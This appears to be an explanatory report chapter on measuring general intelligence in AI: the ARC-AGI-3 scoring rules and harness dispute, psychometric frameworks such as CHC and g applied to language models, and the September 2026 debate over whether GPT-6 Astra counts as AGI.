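If a human needs 10 actions to complete a level, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. But in official tests the Foundation saves money by stopping an agent at five times the human count, which is 50 actions here. The third agent would therefore score zero, and the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%, for an agent that finishes in exactly 50 actions.

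Later levels weigh more. In a game of five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%.

An agent that beats the human on a level can score up to 115% on it, which can make up for a slightly poor score on another level. But its score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of the levels it completed.

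Reports from the launch and from September describe the human baseline differently because the Foundation changed it in between. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original rule: the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the Foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level on 14 April and raised the cap. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky run had too much influence under the old rule. To find the median of an even number of players, the Foundation takes the slower of the middle two, so third place sets the baseline whether four or five people complete the level.

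Suppose four people complete a level in 8, 10, 14 and 30 actions. The baseline was 10 actions under the old rule and is now 14. An agent that takes 20 actions would have scored 25% in March and now scores 49%. When the Foundation rescored the models it had tested at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been first.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level comes only from players who completed it. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 complains that the Foundation never analyses how many people solve each game or what the average person would score. Someone who failed half the games would score far below 100% but would still be part of the evidence that humans can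 solve them all. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* similarly argues that the version 2 leaderboard should list humans at about 53%. These objections affect comparisons with the typical person, but they don't account for the models' low launch scores, since the models completed almost nothing.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1% on it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. Alberto cites these scores to show how large a jump GPT-5.6 Sol made when it reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% in July 2026. In September, the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games it uses for commercial models, at six levels of reasoning effort and with two harnesses at each level.

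| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It discards the reasoning behind each move unless the model writes it down. The Provider Adapter uses two features of OpenAI's own software. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other condenses the history when it becomes too long for the model's input (OpenAI calls this compaction).

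Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its own best score on the standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% result with the adapter also cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% result on the standard harness ($26,098). TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement in a few months.

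### The model and its memory

The argument over harnesses had begun with Sol. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's 7.8% score had puzzled it, because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, rather than the threefold rise in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not cover the same set of games.

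An agent's policy picks the next action from the history so far. The standard harness and the adapter both control how much of that history reaches the model, so each is part of the agent. The Foundation therefore measured two different agents that share a model. The 62.7% score measures Astra when it loses its reasoning after every move and has only its own notes to go by, which is a real disadvantage.

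Which agent to test depends on the purpose. The Foundation keeps the standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparisons between companies, and because the Foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the people in the Foundation's tests remembered what they had been thinking. The Foundation now publishes both scores.

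Giving a system memory is also different from giving it advice. A harness can contain its builders' knowledge of the games, which then accounts for part of the score. Chollet's rule, as The Decoder reports it, forbids harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. It allows general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use, provided that the settings and the cost are reported. The rule applies the idea of developer-aware generalisation to testing, and it allows the Provider Adapter.

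The Foundation's main evidence against custom harnesses comes from one that a team at Duke University built for Claude Opus 4.6, which let the model run programs to search its record of past moves. In a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, but neither is among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* lists as available to researchers building such harnesses. Both may have been new to the Duke team. If so, the result shows that a good way of managing memory can carry over to some new games and fail on others, which is a weaker conclusion than the Foundation's claim that performance on seen games does not transfer to unseen ones.

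TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Whether the result counts under Chollet's rule would depend on how much knowledge of the games the harness contained.

### What a near-perfect score shows

Astra finished the games, and with the adapter and maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even once they could win. Instead, it found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it understands the mechanics, plays about as efficiently as a person.

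This also weakens the objection that *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* raised against o3, since an agent can't try thousands of moves in a game that counts each one. Reasoning and internal computation don't count as actions, so an agent that has learned the rules of a game can still simulate any number of moves before making one. But it has to learn those rules from a small number of real moves, which is the ability Chollet wanted to test.

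People would still be ahead if the score were based on money instead of moves. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 private games used for commercial models. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end to each level, and the Foundation accepts that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data, also disputed in September that Astra is AGI, according to the news outlet Expansión. A score of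 99.9% on 55 games is strong evidence about one kind of learning, but the games provide no evidence about other human skills, such as nursing, carpentry and running a school.

Developers may also have trained their models for the test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. Some indirect evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, where Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game whose mechanics are common, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. Astra came out later still, so it could also have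 been trained on such games. However, this training would not help much unless the games' mechanics resembled those of ARC-AGI-3's private games, which the designers had tried to make unlike anything published.

A deeper problem is that the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only what a system does inside the game. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge plus experience (P + E), and the number of actions is at best a rough guide to E. Before its first game, a language model has already been trained on a large part of everything people have written. Whether that training counts as prior knowledge or experience, it belongs in the denominator.

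Chollet's defence is that the tests are restricted to core knowledge. The formula counts information against a system only if it helps with the task, so a model's knowledge of chemistry should not matter in a game about lengthening and rotating coloured pieces. People bring prior knowledge too. Evolution gave them core knowledge, and many of the Foundation's players had presumably spent years playing video games.

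The defence fails if other knowledge helps in the games, and Astra's play suggests that it does. In tu93 Astra wrote its own maze-solving program, and in s5i5 it kept its notes in a compact algebraic code. Search algorithms and algebra are not core knowledge, and few of the people who came to the test centre could have used them as fluently. Two systems with the same score might therefore have very different values of P, and nobody yet knows how to measure P for a trained model. The action count shows that Astra learned these games in few moves, but not whether it learned efficiently or already had most of the knowledge it needed.

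## Human ability tests applied to machines

A system could get a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games and still forget by the next day everything it had learned. Psychologists give people a battery of different tests so that they don't rely on one kind of problem, and two groups of AI researchers have recently proposed doing the same with machines. Both groups took their lists of abilities largely from research on people.

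### What g is

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is probably also better than average at arithmetic and at continuing a series of numbers. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred from such patterns that the tests share a single underlying factor, now known as g, for general intelligence.

The invented correlations below show how the inference works. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.

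| | Vocabulary | Number series | Arithmetic | Shape rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Shape rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, which psychologists call a positive manifold. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for such a table, and here one is enough. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden factor. If the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and number series is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

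The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that the factor explains. The four squared loadings, 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, average about 0.44, so g explains about 44% of the variance in these tests. In real human samples it typically explains 40 to 50%.

Every number in the table comes from comparing people with one another. A group of identical people would have no differences to correlate, and so no g, however intelligent they were. g therefore describes how members of a population differ, and a strong g does not identify any mechanism within an individual.

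Several mechanisms could produce the same table. Suppose people have ten unrelated skills, each varying equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of six of them. Any two tests then share at least two skills, and their correlation is the number of shared skills divided by six. Every correlation is therefore positive, at least 0.33, even though no single skill has to contribute to every test. This is a simple version of the sampling theory of g. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate but help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more words and then reads better.

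### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

A single factor leaves a lot unexplained, because scores on some tests correlate more closely than g predicts. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes fluid intelligence as the capacity to solve new problems independently of acquired knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the knowledge and skill people gain through learning.

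The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines this distinction, which John Horn developed further, with John Carroll's arrangement of abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has g at the top. Below it are 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, visual processing and short-term memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones. None of the 16 broad abilities is specifically social.

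### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, McGrew and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It excludes physical abilities and the senses of smell and touch, and divides the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
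|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each with its own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the player must infer an unstated rule from feedback on whether each move was right. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation, and full points for the other three.

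To test long-term storage, an examiner might ask a model for an address mentioned earlier in the day, or for the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday. Retrieval includes the ability to avoid making things up. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the model should answer that he never fought there.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, so two graders may disagree. An early news report by Red Hot Cyber, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), put GPT-5 at 58%, one point above the current figure. The definition's website lists no model later than GPT-5, so the published scores no longer describe the leading systems. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

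The total also depends on how one divides the abilities. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas the AGI score makes them two domains. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that CHC theory anchors the list of domains but does not determine the weights, the memory conditions, or the rule for combining scores. The developers choose these, and their choices can change the verdict.

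A well-educated adult might not score 100%, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent mastery of everything tested, which a college degree does not guarantee. They also award 3 points for generating images and short videos. A person can draw, but without equipment can't produce a realistic video of somebody typing, so a few of the points measure something that most well-educated adults cannot do.

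### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Shane Legg), a framework that relies on measured human performance instead of a fixed pass mark. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

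They propose testing each system on a set of private tasks for every faculty, checked by an independent body. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Each system's profile would show the percentage of the sample it beats on each faculty. They think a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness that will probably cause trouble in some real situations.

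Most people would also score below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would be. A machine that is better than the median on all ten therefore has considerably more even abilities than a typical human.

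Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for imaginary systems, because many of the tests do not exist yet. They find large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announces a hackathon that Google launched on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to help fill these gaps.

The two lists treat learning and speed differently. Burnell and colleagues list learning as a separate faculty and say a robust system should retain new skills over time, instead of learning only during training or within one conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues cover much of this under long-term memory storage. Speed makes up a tenth of their total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

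The two groups also disagree about memory aids, much as OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation did about harnesses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that hide a weakness, such as feeding a model a very long history because it cannot store new memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit this has awkward results, since a memory test becomes a search test if everyone can look up the answers.

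### Where social ability goes

Hendrycks and colleagues count theory of mind as part of reasoning and give it 2 points out of 100, both of which GPT-5 earned. In their example, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps have gone mouldy, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know. They count some other social abilities elsewhere, with empathy under common sense and the recognition of facial emotions under vision.

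Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition into social perception, theory of mind and social skills, which include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. A system that can explain what someone believes but works badly with them could still get full marks for theory of mind in the first scheme. In Burnell and colleagues' scheme, its poor cooperation should lower its score on one of ten faculties. They call social cognition a composite faculty, which implies that it is built from more basic ones. Some psychologists who study the origins of social ability would dispute that.

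### A common factor among language models

Some researchers have looked for g in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard test) as a mental test. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), used 29 models and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, that together explained 82% of the variance. The average correlation between tests was 0.56.

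Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) finds a single general factor that explains 66% of the variance across 591 models, well above the usual human figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. A second component explains 7% and separates school arithmetic and programming from harder mathematics and science.

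The 90% figure is the least reliable. It comes from a small sample, and from principal component analysis, which usually gives a larger share than factor analysis because it doesn't separate out the variation specific to each test. But all four studies found mostly or entirely positive correlations, so there is little doubt about the positive manifold.

Language models' scores on different tests may be positively correlated because some models are larger and have more training than others. Similarly, if a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 together, reading ability, long jump distance and shoe size would all be positively correlated, because older children read better, jump farther and have bigger feet. Later language models tend to be larger, have more training and do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that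 in a study of 29 models, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so a company that does both more thoroughly will probably improve on all the benchmarks together. Human g appears even among people of the same age, and the nearest equivalent test for machines would compare models of similar size and training. If a common factor still appeared, it would be harder to attribute to scale.

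Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor is also so strong because models do not get tired or lose concentration, and because the benchmarks in their study were more alike than the tests in a human battery. In their subtitle, they ask whether the factor indicates intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned. The 75% study concludes from its result that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that researchers need tests of more distinct abilities.

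Even a very strong factor would not show that any model is generally intelligent. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test cannot contribute to the correlations. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a factor analysis of models like these would miss the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious.

### Equal averages, different machines

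A total score can hide the same weakness. Suppose one machine scores 60% in all ten domains, while another scores 100% in six and 0% in four. Both average 60%, but only the first can do something useful in every domain. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) raises this objection to equal weighting. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for long-term storage gets 9 points from the two domains, but speed cannot make up for being unable to remember anything new.

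Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point. They say a system with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits poorly with adding up the scores. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead would leave the first machine at 60% and give the second 0%. It would also give GPT-5 0%, which seems too harsh, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation.

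Hernández-Orallo, who had devised the C-test of letter sequences, and several colleagues proposed another solution in 2021. They separated capability, meaning how difficult the tasks are that an agent can manage, from generality, meaning how consistently it solves the easier ones. Their measure starts with a curve showing the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves, the spread is

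√[Ψ(2H − Ψ)],

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite.

The following invented agents face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 60% at every difficulty | 6 | 5 | 4.9 |
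| C | Only those above difficulty 4 | 6 | 7 | 6.9 |

A, B and C have the same capability, but A is the most general and C the least. The machine that scores 100% in six domains and zero in the other four resembles B if every domain has the same mix of easy and hard tasks, because it solves 60% of the tasks at each difficulty level. The machine that scores 60% in every domain resembles A if it solves the easier tasks in each. It resembles B if its failures are unrelated to difficulty, so an even profile across domains does not guarantee high generality.

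Unlike g, this measure of generality applies to a single agent and does not change when other agents are added to the comparison, provided that difficulty is defined without reference to them. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people and found no dominant factor, but some individuals were very general. On the letter sequences, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some hard sequences of the kind they were built for and failed on easy ones with a different pattern.

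With this measure, researchers must choose a scale of difficulty instead of a set of domains. They can calculate difficulty for the letter sequences, but they have no agreed way to calculate it for writing a letter of condolence or finding a tap in an unfamiliar kitchen. If difficulty means the share of people who fail, multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard and recognising a friend is easy. A machine that can do only the multiplication then looks extremely specialised, but a scale based on the amount of computation needed might rank the two tasks the other way round. In the experiments, the researchers measured what agents could already do and left the ability to learn new tasks for later work.

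### Whether the tests measure the same thing

A person's score on a mental test often predicts abilities that the test doesn't include. For example, someone who can repeat a long list of numbers backwards probably also has a good working memory for following an argument. This inference fails for a text editor, which can reverse a list of any length but can't follow an argument. Evidence that a test has construct validity in people, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, therefore doesn't automatically apply to machines.

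Working memory and reasoning are closely related in people, but *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-4 full marks for working memory with text, in tasks such as adding a number to a list and then reversing it, and no points for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning, while its score for textual working memory was the same as GPT-4's. Coarse scores from two models are weak evidence, but they suggest that an examiner can't infer one of these abilities from the other in a machine.

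A model may also have been trained on a published test and its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar but distinct ones, and treat success on any particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests in several formats, because the way a question is presented can make both people and models do unusually well or badly.

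Defenders of human tests can reply that they don't need to infer a mechanism. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge what a system can accomplish, not how. If a machine understands documents as well as people do, it can read, even if nothing inside it resembles human reading. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also rejects the idea that verbal tests are unfair because language models are trained on language. Psychologists have long valued such tests, and David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, argued in 1939 for combining verbal and nonverbal tasks.

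This reply works when the test samples tasks that people want done. Understanding a warranty or planning a trip is useful in itself, so success needs no further interpretation. The reply is weaker for card sorting and lists of digits, which matter mainly because they predict other things in people. Someone has to show that they predict the same things in machines. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance, and say that cognitive tests cannot replace trying a system on the work it is meant to do.

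## Human work as the measure, and the 2026 claims of general intelligence

Some definitions of AGI use work as the measure instead of mental faculties. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This avoids the problem of what a test score means for a machine. A firm can judge an accounting system by whether it keeps the accounts correctly, without testing how many digits it can repeat backwards.

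### Which work, which workers

"Most" work can mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Suppose a town has 60 carers and builders who earn £20,000 a year each, and 40 office workers who earn £40,000 each. Office work then makes up 40% of the jobs but 57% of the wages. A system that outperforms only the office workers would outperform people at most work measured by wages, but not by jobs. Neither measure includes bringing up one's own children, because nobody pays for it.

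The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Once machines can do a task cheaply, people stop earning money from it, so the work that still pays well tends to be work that machines do badly. A system might outperform people at most of the paid work of 2020 but not at most of the paid work of a later year. Fixing a date would solve this, but the charter's definition doesn't include one.

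It doesn't specify the humans either. A bookkeeping system could be compared with an average bookkeeper, an excellent one or a whole firm of accountants. Nobody would expect the bookkeeper to work without a spreadsheet, and by 2026 she may well use an AI model too. If she can give any task to the system she is being compared with, it will be hard for the system to outperform her.

### Levels of performance and breadth

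*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind first published in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis has five levels of performance, above a bottom row for things that aren't AI.

| Level | Performance |
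|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Deep Blue is a virtuoso system, but a narrow one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Morris and colleagues placed the then-leading language models at Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people meant by AGI. Models have since improved so much that the placement is only of historical interest.

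"Skilled" means having the skill in question, which greatly changes the comparison. A machine with shaky Hungarian is better at the language than nearly all the world's adults but worse than nearly everyone in Budapest. The grid therefore specifies which humans to use more clearly than the charter does. It does not specify how many tasks make a range "wide", and examiners would still have to decide which tools the machine and the humans may use for each task.

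A grid with only two degrees of breadth puts a system that can do all of a firm's office work in the same column as either a chess program or a person. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade breadth too, describing AI agents on separate scales for generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. The charter combines generality and autonomy, but separating them is useful because a system that needs a person's approval at every step could still be very general.

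### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. AGI Society reports that he added that he thought "we're there". On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Brockman responded that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Because Brockman's claim can apply to any of three models, one of them unreleased, it can't depend on how Astra did in a particular test.

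The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) states that Brockman was using the charter's definition, but paraphrases it as systems generally smarter than humans, which is a different test. AGI Society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that both had offered informal ones earlier in the year. Brockman, who then thought OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way there, expected AI to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang said AGI had already been achieved, by which he meant an agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon faded. An agent could meet that definition with one lucky app, whatever else it couldn't do, and Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

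Huang also had a financial interest in the answer. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". This interest is a reason to check Huang's claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results most relevant to the charter. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps, it scored 41.4%, against 18.1% for Sol and 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These are large improvements, but they can't show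 that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because none of the figures compares it with people who do these tasks for a living, and all the tasks are on a computer.

The same page lists some tests on which other models score higher than Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while three Claude models scored between 63% and 65%. If Astra is AGI because it is good at so many things, there is a strong case that those models are AGI too.

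### Tests that somebody had proposed beforehand

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and in Steve Wozniak's coffee test, it makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine must be able to do the jobs people do for pay. The society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. It also noted that Astra had no direct results on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

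Some of the evidence people cited for Astra came from another system. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it.

Marcus favours a test he had agreed with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), they set out ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if it could, and Brundage $20,000 if it couldn't.

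Four of the tasks are ones they might expect of ordinary adults:

- following a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies without inventing anything
- learning a new video game within hours

Two of the tasks, writing sound legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need a human expert's skill. The last four, which are at the limit of human ability, are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

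A panel of judges decides. The system may be adjusted for different tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Each task should take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in a strange kitchen, partly because hardware is hard to predict.

Eight successes must include at least two of the last four tasks, since only six tasks are below that top group. Hardly any human could manage that. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as Marcus and Brundage say, but failing is weak evidence against it.

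Business Today reports Marcus's view that Astra meets only one or two of the ten tasks. He may be right, but he is a party to the bet, and the judges haven't ruled. Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with the adapter is relevant to the video-game task, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the formal-proof task, but neither settles whether Astra meets them. The updated terms for proofs, for example, require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

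Later assessments have not produced an agreed test. Computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". After OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Live Science reported a warning from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. That explanation doesn't fit its ARC-AGI-3 score very well, because the adapter raised that score by letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning.

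### One system, several verdicts

Much of the disagreement about Astra would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for many years, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn much better. Several months before Astra's release, a commentary in Nature had also declared that AGI was here. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the commentary's criterion of "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where clear examples of intelligence guide what counts as sufficient.

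| What counts as AGI | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|
| An open-ended range of uses (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, and earlier models too |
| Sufficient breadth and depth (the Nature commentary) | Yes, if earlier models qualified |
| Outperforming humans at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as humans (the ARC Prize Foundation) | Not shown |
| Eight of the ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, in Marcus's view |
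| Learning far more from far less (Bach) | No |

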